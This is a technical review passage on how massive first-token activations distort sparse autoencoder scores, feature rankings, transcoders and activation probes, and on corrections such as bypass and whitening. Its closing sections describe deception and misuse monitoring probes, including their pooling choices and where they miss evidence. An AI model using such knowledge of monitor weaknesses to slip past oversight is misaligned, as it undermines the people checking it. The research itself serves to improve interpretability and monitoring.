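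The pattern is clear, although the two columns come from different texts. In GPT-2 and Gemma, the filtered SAE did more damage than removing the component because it both lost the component and added a large error. In Pythia and Qwen, it kept the component and did less damage.

An accurate substitute for the large component can be very simple. Replacing it with a separate average for each position raised GPT-2's loss only from 3.929 to 3.933. The first token's reconstruction has to be accurate, but it can be nearly the same for every text.

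### Qwen Scope on unfiltered text

The same problem can affect anyone who uses a published SAE without checking which tokens it was trained on. Qwen Scope is a 2026 set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models. Its developers removed activations with extreme norms during training but did not specify the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tested six of these SAEs on Qwen3-8B-Base, with and without tokens whose activation norm exceeded ten times the median. The table shows results for the three SAEs with 50 active features.

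| Layer | FVU on all tokens | FVU without extreme tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 102% | 24% |
| 18 | 23% | 33% |
| 30 | 7% | 28% |

The cutoff removed about 0.8% of tokens. The texts had up to 128 tokens, so this is about one token per text, as expected if only the first token is extreme.

At layer 7, the sparse autoencoder clearly fails on the extreme tokens. Doubling the number of active features to 100 reduced the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) from 24% to 21% on the remaining tokens but raised it from 102% to 110% on all tokens. At layer 18, the failure is easier to miss because including the extreme tokens lowers the FVU. But outside the first principal component, the squared error was about 21 times the variance with those tokens and 0.34 times without them.

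The SAE at layer 30 doesn't have this problem. Its error outside PC1 was about 30% of the variance with or without the extreme tokens. A cutoff of 20 times the median would have removed none of those tokens at this layer, so the developers' filter may have left them in the training data.

Delisle and Tan measured only reconstruction error for Qwen Scope, not splice loss. Judging by their own filtered SAEs, replacing the first token's activation with its reconstruction would probably raise the loss considerably at layers 7 and 18. A user can avoid this by leaving the original activation in place at extreme tokens.

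### Transcoders

A transcoder is like an SAE but predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input. Researchers use transcoders to trace how features in one layer produce features in later ones. In most blocks, the output at position 0 is not extreme, so a transcoder has no special difficulty there. The exceptions are the step-up and step-down blocks, whose outputs in the running example have a length of about 3,000.

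Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing the output of a single attention or feed-forward block usually raises the loss less than replacing the residual stream, even when the relative error is similar. They suggest this is because each block contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in its output is small compared with the whole. At position 0, this reasoning fails for the step-up block, which supplies almost the entire vector. If a transcoder outputs 2,900 instead of 3,000, its error of 100 is as large as an ordinary activation. The later layers still receive a vector pointing in nearly the right direction, but the step-down block will probably subtract about 3,000 and leave −100 behind.

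Delisle and Tan removed the part of a single feed-forward block's output that lay along PC1 of the middle layer. This raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91 when done in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and from 2.58 to 10.11 in the fourth layer of Qwen-2.5-7B. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. Restoring the correct PC1 component in the middle layer did not help, presumably because the layers before it had already run without a working sink.

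The same intervention changed the loss by less than 0.02 in GPT-2 and both Gemma models. These models may build up the large component over several blocks, or later blocks may restore what is missing. A transcoder's error at position 0 could therefore greatly increase the loss in one model but barely affect it in another.

Circuit-tracing methods can hide this problem. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that uses transcoders to draw a graph of the features behind a particular prediction. It keeps the attention weights and normalisation factors from the original run so that the connections between features are linear. It also adds error nodes, which represent the difference between each feed-forward block's real output and the transcoder's reconstruction.

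Together, these choices prevent a bad reconstruction at position 0 from weakening the sink while the program builds the graph. But the graph then can't show why heads attend to the sink, and some of the first token's influence may pass through error nodes that nobody can interpret. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that transcoder circuits in general often miss features that matter for attention, and that large errors can obscure important mechanisms.

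Interventions on features differ because the experimenter chooses where to make them. Hanna and colleagues suppressed the features for Spanish in Gemma-2-2B at every position except the BOS token, which avoids disturbing the sink. The model then continued a Spanish prompt in English.

### Other substitutes

The problem also occurs without learned dictionaries. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, filtered out parts of the residual stream according to how strongly they relate to the model's vocabulary. The filters could remove large parts of the signal with little increase in loss, as long as they preserved the attention sinks. The directions most weakly related to the vocabulary carried the signal for the sink. A researcher who judged directions only by their effect on the predicted word would probably discard them.

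Replacing the normalisation step causes a different problem. LayerNorm scales each token differently, which makes a model's computation harder to trace. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) substituted fixed scales and trained the model further until it worked with them. If one scale, chosen for ordinary tokens of norm 100, applied to every position, the normalised vector of a first token with norm 3,000 would be 30 times too long. An attention score of 8 for that token would become 240, and a score of −2 would become −60, so the token would receive either all of a head's attention or none. Heimersheim initially gave position 0 a separate scale.

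Massive activations do not explain every large error at an unusual token. Adler, Byers and Crovella also found errors at boundary tokens with their mean-field method, which approximates how attention changes the average representation. They checked whether massive activations caused these errors and found that they did not.

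## How massive activations distort SAE scores and feature rankings, and the corrections

An SAE that reconstructs the first token badly can have a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) above 100%, as Qwen Scope does at layer 7. If it reconstructs that token well, its FVU can be very low even when it reconstructs the other tokens poorly. Massive activations also affect which features look important, so feature rankings from two training runs may have almost nothing in common.

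Delisle and Tan studied both problems in ten models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, Qwen-2.5-7B, two Llama-3.1 models and two Gemma-2 models. They trained TopK SAEs on 5 million activations from the middle of each model, using Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Each SAE had four times as many features as the activation had coordinates, and could use 64 features per token. They usually repeated the training with five random seeds, which set the initial weights and data order.

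### From total error to content error

Errors along PC1 and errors at right angles to it add up separately. If PC1 holds a share $w$ of the variance, then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}},$$

where content FVU compares the error outside PC1 with the variance outside PC1. In these SAEs, the error along PC1 was less than 0.3% of the total squared error, so the first term nearly vanishes:

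$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w}.$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 99.888%, so content accounts for only 0.112% of the variance. The total FVU is 0.037%, which means the SAE explains 99.96% of all the variance but leaves about 33% of the content variance (0.037/0.112) unexplained. The content FVU is about 890 times the total FVU.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
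|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.9% | 22.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAE ranks best of the nine by total FVU but worst by content FVU, while the Gemma-2-9B SAE moves from worst to fifth. Comparing SAEs across models by total FVU therefore mostly measures how extreme the models' largest activations are.

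Total FVU also depends on text length. In the running example, the factor $1/(1-w)$ is $1+900/n$ for texts of $n$ tokens, so it falls from 8.0 at 128 tokens to 1.4 at 2,048. Delisle and Tan observed almost the same change in a published SAE for Pythia-160M. Its total FVU rose from 2.4% on 128-token texts to 11.9% on 2,049-token texts, while its content FVU fell only slightly, from 19.4% to 17.8%.

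Content FVU excludes PC1, the component that the model may depend on most. An SAE that replaced PC1 with its average would badly damage Qwen's predictions, yet it could still have a content FVU of zero. Content FVU also removes only that one direction, so it still includes the extreme tokens. In Qwen, by Delisle and Tan's figures, the few tokens with very large norms account for about a quarter of the squared content error.

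An SAE with a content FVU of 33% may still have learned something useful. When the researchers instead described each token's content with its 64 largest principal components, 47% of the content variance in Qwen and 36% in GPT-2 remained unexplained, compared with 32% and 14% for the SAEs on the same activations.

### Why the most important features fail to recur

To measure a feature's importance, Delisle and Tan set its strength to zero in the reconstruction and recorded how much the model's loss rose. They counted a feature as recurring if another training run produced a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They cite an earlier comparison by Paulo and Belrose, in which only about 30% of SAE features in Llama-3-8B recurred.

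In GPT-2, 46.6% of all features recurred in another run, but only 5.5% of the 50 most important ones did. The top-50 rate was 4% to 6% in Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. One might expect important features to recur more often than others, because the model itself should determine them more strongly. The problem affects only the top of the ranking, where researchers usually choose the features they study. Among GPT-2's top 300 features, 60% recurred.

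The cause is that many different sets of features can reconstruct PC1. Suppose the first token's component along PC1 has length $a=3{,}000$. One feature pointing along PC1 with a strength of 3,000 would reproduce it. So would two features that point in the directions

$$d_{\pm}=\cos\theta\,v\pm\sin\theta\,u,$$

where $v$ is the direction of PC1 and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. Each needs a strength of $a/(2\cos\theta)$. If $\cos\theta=0.3$, that is 5,000, so each feature contributes 1,500 along PC1 and about 4,770 sideways. The sideways parts point in opposite directions and cancel, which leaves a perfect reconstruction.

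Another training run can produce a different $u$, since an activation with hundreds of coordinates has many possible directions. If the new $u$ is at right angles to the first, the two runs' features have a similarity of at most $0.3^2=0.09$, far below the threshold of 0.7.

Setting one of the two features to zero removes half of the reconstruction's PC1 component and leaves a sideways vector of length 4,770, so the reconstruction points more than 70 degrees away from the correct direction. The error has length 5,000, whereas removing both features would leave an error of 3,000. Each feature looks extremely important because removing it breaks the cancellation, so its apparent importance is weak evidence of what the model computes.

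Real dictionaries use many more features to reconstruct PC1. On tokens with very large norms in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active features had a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with PC1. This threshold includes features that tilt only slightly towards PC1, at angles of up to 84 degrees. Delisle and Tan call the features that jointly reconstruct PC1 *tiles*. Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its active dictionary, and at most 2.6% of them recurred across runs. Half of the dictionaries also had one or two features that pointed mostly along PC1, and these recurred in every run.

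To check that the damage came from broken cancellation, the researchers split each top-50 feature in GPT-2 into its PC1 part and its sideways part. Removing only the sideways part produced 97.5% of the full effect, and removing only the PC1 part produced about 1%. Removing these 50 features one at a time raised the loss by a total of 4.83, but removing 455 PC1-aligned features together raised it by only 2.39. One would expect this if the sideways parts cancel each other.

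The unstable feature ranking in GPT-2 depends on setting strengths to zero as well as on how the SAE reconstructs PC1. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each active feature's strength with another of its own non-zero values, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred, though only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did. The first token's vector in GPT-2 is almost the same in every text, so a tile probably has almost the same strength each time, and swapping one value for another would not disturb the cancellation.

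### How much of this happens at position 0?

In Llama-3.1-8B, the tiles are active almost exclusively at the BOS token. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1-aligned features are also common at other tokens, where they make up about 27 of the 64 active features on an ordinary token, compared with about 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B. This fits the earlier finding that dropping position 0 removes PC1's dominance in Llama but not in Qwen.

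Delisle and Tan also re-ranked the features in GPT-2 without counting the loss at the first position. With the same trained SAEs, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 5.5% to 70%. The tiles' apparent importance in GPT-2 must therefore come mainly from the model's prediction at position 0 of each text.

Removing a typical top-50 feature raised GPT-2's average loss by 0.097. With about 70 predictions per text, the loss at position 0 would have to rise by almost 7 to produce this increase alone. That is possible, since guessing at random among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. Because about 63 features contribute to the reconstruction, removing one leaves a much smaller error than in the two-feature example. This error may be too small to disturb the attention sink but still large compared with what remains at position 0 after the model subtracts the massive component.

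The ranking problem disappears where PC1 is weak. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 explains only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features recurred. In the middle of Pythia-160M, removing PC1 from the activations before training raised the recurrence rate from 4% to 86%, and removing more components made little difference.

### Penalising the strength of features

TopK limits how many features are active but not how strong they are. In the example, the two tilted features have a total strength of 10,000, while a single feature along PC1 needs only 3,000. In general the pair needs a total strength of $a/\cos\theta$, so tilted features always incur a larger penalty if training penalises strength. The older L1 method penalises strength by adding $\beta\sum_j z_j$ to the loss, where $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$.

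Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2. When they raised $\beta$ from 0 to 0.3, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of active features and the content FVU each changed by less than 1%.

However, the top-ranked features were still mostly aligned with PC1. The number of features whose squared cosine with PC1 was between 0.01 and 0.3 grew from 65 to about 1,300 per run, and these features still made up 73% of the top 50. They recurred because different runs now reconstructed PC1 in similar ways, so a ranking can be reproducible and still contain mostly features that reconstruct PC1. The penalty also failed badly in a separate set of ten GPT-2 runs with $\beta=0.3$, where almost all features stopped activating and the SAEs did no better on content than predicting the average activation.

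The type of SAE matters for the same reason. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch, not the number per token. JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero. A gated SAE computes separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is, and its usual penalty applies to the first computation. The table shows the percentage of the top 50 features that recurred.

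| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10 | 18 | 26 | 15 | 97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |

This comparison ranks only the 1,500 features with the largest average squared activations, so some TopK figures differ from those for the full dictionary. For Llama-3.1-8B, the TopK figure is 56% here but 39.5% when the ranking includes all active features.

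Gated SAEs gave the most erratic results. For Pythia-6.9B, raising the penalty coefficient from 7 to 8 increased the rate from 15% to 77%. Delisle and Tan then added a penalty on feature strength to the gated SAEs for GPT-2. When this penalty changed only the parameters that set strength, 89% of the top 50 recurred, compared with 10% when it acted only through the encoder shared with the gate. This is good evidence that the lack of a penalty on strength causes much of the instability.

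But returning to ReLU with an L1 penalty would shrink the strength of every active feature, which is partly why Gao and colleagues adopted TopK. They also found that TopK reconstructs activations better with the same number of active features.

A third option is to start training with one feature already pointing along PC1. In GPT-2, this reduced the typical number of tiles from 65 to 1 and raised top-50 recurrence from 5.5% to 68%, but content FVU worsened from 14.9% to 16.5%.

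### Features that track position

Some features related to position are stable. Gao and colleagues found the same two most frequently active features in every GPT-2 small SAE they examined. One becomes stronger later in the text and is active on about 40% of tokens. The other becomes stronger towards the beginning, except at the first position, and is active on about 35% of tokens.

The feature for the first position came third. It was active on about 30% of tokens, even though only one token in each 64-token text is first. Its activations at later positions were much weaker and had no recognisable pattern. Gao and colleagues suspect that these activations reflect accidental overlap with the first-position direction. The feature was always paired with another that pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction. They suggest that training had partly failed and that the second feature cancels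 the accidental activations.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They studied features active on more than 10% of tokens and found that most of the very frequent ones form such opposing pairs. Feature strengths cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. On this view, each pair is a sensible way to describe one line in activation space.

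They tested this by removing the directions of the frequent features from the activations in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and training a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned far fewer frequent features than one trained on the full activations. Removing the directions of the same number of rarer features did not have this effect. Something in the activations themselves therefore produces the frequent features, but this doesn't show that each one has a clear meaning, and Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain fewer than half of them.

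Some of the features they could explain track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Those for sentences and paragraphs appear mainly before layer 10, while those for the whole text appear throughout the model. The Gemma Scope dictionaries also contain an opposing pair of features that reconstructs most of the first principal component (PC1), and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not remove it. Lieberum and colleagues excluded the BOS token when they trained these SAEs, so the pair probably does not exist to reconstruct the massive activation at position 0. Ordinary tokens also have a PC1, which accounts for about 20% of their variance in the middle of Gemma 2 2B.

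### Excluding special tokens

The simplest correction is to exclude special tokens from training and scoring, which works well when the BOS token is the only extreme one. For SAEs released by other researchers, Delisle and Tan measured the ratio of content FVU to total FVU, which is close to 1 when PC1 barely affects the score.

| Released SAEs | Treatment of extreme tokens | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|
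| Llama Scope | Special tokens excluded | 1.02 |
| Gemma Scope | Special tokens excluded | 1.05 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Special tokens excluded | 2.1 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | Every activation scaled to the same length | 1.03 |
| Pythia-160M | None, but texts of 2,049 tokens | 1.49 |
| Qwen Scope | None in scoring | 98.8 |

Removing tokens with extreme norms reduced the Qwen Scope ratio to about 1.03 in the early and middle layers.

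Gemma Scope 2 shows the limits of this correction. A ratio of 2.1 means that PC1 holds about half of the variance even without special tokens. The extra variance could come from extreme tokens later in the text or from coordinates that are large at many tokens, and we can't tell which from the ratio alone. A low median can also be misleading. In the middle of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the ratio was 1.56, so an SAE with a total FVU of 14.6% had a content FVU of 22.7%.

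Excluding special tokens costs nothing in training, but the SAE may then fail badly if someone uses it to replace the excluded activations.

### Rescaling the activations

Gao and colleagues believe that one of the main effects of scaling every activation to the same length is to give the first positions less weight in training. Dividing all activations by one fixed number, as Lieberum and colleagues do, doesn't have this effect because the activations keep the same relative lengths.

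Scores computed on normalised activations are not comparable with scores computed on the original activations. For the same OpenAI dictionary, the ratio of content FVU to total FVU is 1.03 after normalisation and 10.9 at the original scale.

Whitening rescales *directions* instead of tokens. It divides the activation's coordinate along each principal component by that coordinate's standard deviation, so that PC1 counts no more than any other direction in training. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025), Saraswatula and Klindt report that whitening raised the score of TopK SAEs from 0.754 to 0.809 on a test of how well single features identify properties of a text. Explained variance fell slightly.

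### Removing PC1 and restoring it

Delisle and Tan propose a more direct correction, which they call *bypass*. They subtract the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the exact component back to the output:

$$\hat{x}=\mu+v\,v^{\top}(x-\mu)+\hat{r},$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation, $v$ is the direction of PC1 and $\hat r$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the rest. The model receives the large component that its attention sinks need, and the SAE doesn't have to spend features on it.

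In Qwen, bypass reduced content FVU from 33.0% to 21.8% and splice loss from 0.115 to 0.065. The improvements were much smaller in the other eight models, where content FVU fell by 1% to 5% of its original value. Splice loss fell by about 10% in the two largest Pythia models and by 3% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Bypass stores one extra number per token, so Delisle and Tan also trained versions with 63 features plus the PC1 component. The table compares these with the alternatives. "Loss" is the model's loss when the reconstructions replace its original activations.

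| Training method | GPT-2: content FVU | GPT-2: loss | Qwen-2.5-7B: content FVU | Qwen-2.5-7B: loss | Gemma-2-2B: content FVU | Gemma-2-2B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.7% | 4.114 | 32.3% | 2.505 | 19.8% | 3.042 |
| Each activation normalised | 13.8% | 4.129 | 47.4% | 2.656 | 19.5% | 3.038 |
| Whitening | 13.4% | 4.136 | 19.6% | 2.465 | 20.0% | 3.041 |
| Bypass | 13.4% | 4.116 | 20.2% | 2.465 | 19.5% | 3.036 |

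In Qwen, whitening and bypass are equally good by these measures, and normalisation is clearly worse than no correction. Whitening also raised Qwen's total FVU to 2.4 times the standard value, presumably because it reduces the training penalty for errors along PC1. In GPT-2, no method reduced the loss with this budget. The choice of correction therefore matters a great deal in Qwen but very little in GPT-2 or Gemma, at least for reconstruction.

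Bypass requires training a new SAE. It also leaves PC1 unexplained, because the added component is a copy of part of the original activation. A researcher who wants to know how the model builds its attention sink has to study that component separately.

### Dropping PC1-aligned features from the ranking

For an existing SAE, a researcher can exclude from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removed 0.7% to 3.9% of active features. The table shows the percentage of features that recurred in another run.

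| Model | All features | Top 50, standard | Top 50, aligned features dropped | Top 50, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6 | 90 | 92 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4 | 4 | 96 | 95.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6 | 95 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87 | 96 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92 | 92 | 94.5 |

Dropping the aligned features makes the ranking about as reproducible as bypass does, without any new training. It is the better first step if the aim is only to choose features to study. The features it selects have much smaller effects, though. In GPT-2, removing a typical one raises the loss by 0.013 instead of 0.097. Dropping features also doesn't improve the reconstruction, and the cutoff may exclude some meaningful features that lie partly along PC1, such as those that track position.

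### Where correction does not help

Bypass had little room to improve the results for the two Gemma-2 models, because PC1 is less dominant in them and their most important features already recurred in most runs. In Gemma-2-9B, the improvement could be due to chance.

Delisle and Tan also tested whether the corrected features were easier to interpret. One language model described each feature from examples of text that activated it, and another used the description to predict which new excerpts would activate it. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect prediction would score 1. With bypass, the average score for the top 100 features rose from 0.47 to 0.73 in GPT-2 and from 0.52 to 0.72 in Qwen, but fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B.

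The drop in Llama's score may not be a real loss, because features that are active only at the BOS token may have inflated the original score. Many of Llama's top features under standard training are of this kind, which makes them very easy to describe and detect. Bypass replaces them with features that respond to ordinary text, and the resulting score is similar to those of the other corrected models.

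Bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model the researchers tested when they used 20 SAE features to classify texts by sentiment, topic or emotion. It also didn't make SAE features more reproducible across the whole dictionary. Between 44% and 68% of them recurred with bypass, about the same as without it.

The results were even weaker in DINOv2, an image model in which PC1 held 96% of the variance. Bypass reduced content FVU only from 34.3% to 33.3%, and the share of all features that recurred fell from 29% to 17%. A version trained with register tokens did not have the dominant direction, and PC1 held only 4% of the variance across its image patches.

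## What the first token does to probes

A sparse autoencoder has to reproduce the first token's activation because later tokens attend to it. A probe only reads activations, so an error at the first token affects the probe's prediction but not the model. The prediction can be wrong because the first token's activation contains no information about the rest of the text, because massive activations hide the information it does contain, or because it distorts an average over all positions.

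### No information about later text

Suppose a probe has to detect whether a passage describes a fraud. Because of the causal mask, a probe at position 0 can only guess from the first word. If the tokenizer puts the same BOS token before every passage, the probe gives every passage the same score.

Researchers often measure probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. At a fixed BOS token, a probe gives every example the same score, so its AUROC at that position is exactly 0.5, the same as guessing, whatever the model or training method. The same is true of every token in a fixed opening, such as a standard system prompt.

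Some training methods give every token the label of its whole passage. The same BOS vector then appears with both labels, so the probe's best prediction there is the share of positive passages. With equal classes, the average loss at that position cannot fall below $\ln 2\approx 0.69$.

In models without a causal mask, such as BERT, the token at position 0 can attend to the whole text, and researchers routinely classify texts from its activation. This method doesn't transfer to models that predict the next token, because their causal mask prevents the first token from attending to later ones.

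Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained deception probes on pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the assistant to be honest and the other tells it to be deceptive, but both continue with the same unfinished true statement. The probes read only the activations on that statement. Its words are identical in both prompts, so the activations can differ only because attention has carried information from the instruction to these later tokens. Three of the five probes perfectly separated the honest prompts from the deceptive ones in new pairs of this kind.

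### What survives the massive activation

In models without a BOS token, position 0 contains information about the first word, but in the middle layers the massive activation makes the normalised vectors of different first tokens almost identical. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compare these near-constant vectors to extra parameters of the model.

The small coordinates can still contain information about the word. Suppose two first tokens have the same massive coordinates, and the remaining parts of their vectors each have length 100 and point in unrelated directions. The two vectors are then about 141 apart, as far apart as two ordinary tokens. A linear probe on the original activations can give the massive coordinates zero weight and use the others. After RMSNorm, the distance is about 3, compared with 90 for ordinary tokens, so a probe on the normalized activations needs weights 30 times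 as large to produce the same difference in score.

We can also expect the non-massive coordinates to matter, because a good model should predict a different next word after a first word such as "United" than after "The". Position 0 cannot get information from any other position, so whatever distinguishes the two words must pass through the middle layers in its own residual stream. If the massive coordinates are nearly constant, most of that information has to be in the others.

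The large component also varies slightly between first tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan compared its size at 862 first tokens with how often each token occurred in their training sample. The rank correlation was −0.62, so more common first tokens tended to have smaller components. The component almost completely determines the vector's length, which RMSNorm then removes. A probe on the original activations could therefore use the component's size to help predict the token's frequency, but the model's later blocks mostly cannot.

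These results don't show how much a probe could learn from the small coordinates alone. A direct test would remove the massive coordinates at position 0 and train a probe at each layer to identify the first word from the remaining ones.

### A pooled average encodes text length

Many probes average the activations of all tokens and classify the result. With $n$ tokens, the average is

$$\bar{x}=\frac{x_0}{n}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}x_i .$$

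In the running example, $x_0$ has length 3,000 and an ordinary activation has length 100. If $x_0$ is the same for every text, it contributes a vector to the pooled vector that always points in the same direction. In a text of $n$ tokens, this contribution is $30/n$ times as long as an ordinary activation, which is 1.9 times at 16 tokens, 0.47 at 64 and 0.06 at 512. The pooled vector therefore encodes the length of the text, most strongly when the text is short. This result is derived from the example, not measured.

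Whether the first token harms a probe depends on the labels. Suppose the difference in content between two classes moves the pooled vector by 10. The difference in length between a 16-token text and a 64-token text moves it by about 141, but if length is unrelated to the label, a trained classifier can give this direction almost no weight and use the thousands of others.

The first token distorts a probe when one class has shorter texts than the other. The effect is clearest in a difference-of-means probe, which subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other. If the texts are 20 tokens long in one class and 25 in the other, the first token contributes $3{,}000/20-3{,}000/25=30$ to the difference, while the content contributes only 10. On new data, the content difference changes the probe's score by $10\times10=100$, but lengthening a text from 20 tokens to 40 changes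 it by $75\times30=2{,}250$, so the probe mainly detects short texts.

### What the usual corrections fix

Centring subtracts the average pooled vector. If all texts have the same length, this removes the first token's contribution. But with equal numbers of 16-token and 64-token texts, it leaves about +70 for the short ones and −70 for the long ones, so the difference between them is unchanged.

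Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The massive coordinates then vary no more than the others, and since they are only two of 4,096, they no longer dominate. But they still encode length, which a probe can use. The standard deviations should come from pooled vectors if the probe reads pooled vectors.

Regularisation can make the problem worse. The usual L2 penalty grows with the square of the probe's weights, so it favours directions in which small weights have large effects. To change the score by 1, a probe needs a weight of 0.1 on the content difference of 10, but only 0.007 on the length difference of 141, so the penalty for using length is about 200 times smaller. If length predicts the label in the training data, regularisation on unstandardised activations therefore favours a probe that uses it.

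Dropping position 0 from the average removes the $x_0/n$ term exactly, and it loses no information about the text if that position holds a fixed BOS token. It is the best of these corrections for GPT-2 and for Llama-3.1-8B with its BOS token. Qwen-2.5-7B and Pythia-1.4B also have extreme tokens at later positions, so their averages can still depend on how many extreme tokens a text contains and how long it is.

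Even a perfect correction for massive activations would leave other information about position in the activations. Delisle and Tan trained linear regressions to predict the logarithm of a token's position from its activation. In eight models, the full activation explained 92% to 99% of the variation. PC1 alone explained only 17% to 26%, and the activation without PC1 still explained 68% to 95%. Matching the lengths of the two classes' examples in the training data removes the length difference that a probe could otherwise use to tell them apart.

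### Evidence from text classification

The large component seems to have very little effect on ordinary classification tasks. Delisle and Tan trained probes on activations averaged over the first 64 tokens of each text, using two sentiment tasks, one news-topic task and one emotion task. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four tasks for five of their eight models.

| Model | Full activation | PC1 removed | PC1 alone |
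|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 38.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 83.9% | 83.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 86.4% | 38.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.2% | 86.3% | 38.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.4% | 86.6% | 39.8% |

Removing PC1 changed scores by no more than 0.17 percentage points in any of the eight models. PC1 alone was barely better than random guessing, which would score about 35% on these tasks.

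Their sparse probes, which use 20 SAE features instead of the whole activation, are consistent with this result. Bypass changed average accuracy by only −0.3 to +1.0 points, although the changes on individual tasks ranged from −2.4 to +3.1 points.

This is strong evidence that the large component does little harm when training and test texts come from the same source. It is weaker evidence about the length problem, because length was probably not a useful shortcut in these datasets: PC1 alone hardly predicted the labels. The 64-token limit also gives all longer texts the same $n$. A more demanding test would make one class shorter in training and the other shorter at test time, then compare probes with and without position 0.

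The choice of tokens affected accuracy much more than removing PC1 did. With 20 standard SAE features, averaging over tokens was 8 to 18 points more accurate than using the last token alone. Switching to the last token just to avoid position 0 may therefore reduce accuracy far more than including the first token would.

The last token can also be extreme, as the full stop of a one-sentence text often is in Llama-2-7B.

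### Which tokens monitoring probes use

Companies and researchers now use probes to monitor models for misuse or deception, and the texts in deployment can differ greatly from the training data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of combining tokens in Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. Attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token, performed best overall, closely followed by a softmax-weighted average and a plain mean. The last token alone performed poorly, probably because the evidence is spread throughout a conversation.

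In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead trained difference-of-means probes only on the last token. The table compares these choices with those of Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who studied probes for cyber misuse.

| Work | Property | Tokens read | Pooling | Results broken down by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Cyber misuse | All prompt tokens | Mean, moving average, attention, maximum, sliding window | Dataset and context length |
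| McKenzie and colleagues | High stakes | Whole input | Mean, maximum, last token, softmax, attention, sliding window | Dataset |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Deception | Assistant's reply | Last token, mean, attention | Dataset |
| Bajwa and Poesio | High stakes | Message text without template tokens | Last token, mean, attention | Dataset |
| Palit and colleagues | Toxicity, sentiment, reasoning, truthfulness | Last token | None | Concept and layer |

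None of these breakdowns is by token position, so they can't show how much position 0 contributes.

Bajwa and Poesio removed template tokens from their high-stakes data because these made up 53% of each training example and diluted the signal. Their deception probes read only the reply, a median of six tokens, which keeps the BOS token out of the average. If an extreme BOS token like the one in the running example were included as a seventh, it would add a vector of length 430, more than four times the length of an ordinary activation, to the average.

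The best pooling method depended on where the evidence was. On conversations unlike the training data, the best high-stakes probe averaged over tokens and had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.69 for a probe on the last token. For sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false belief, the last-token probe was best, at 0.88. The sycophancy replies followed a template and usually differed only in the final word, so averaging diluted the difference.

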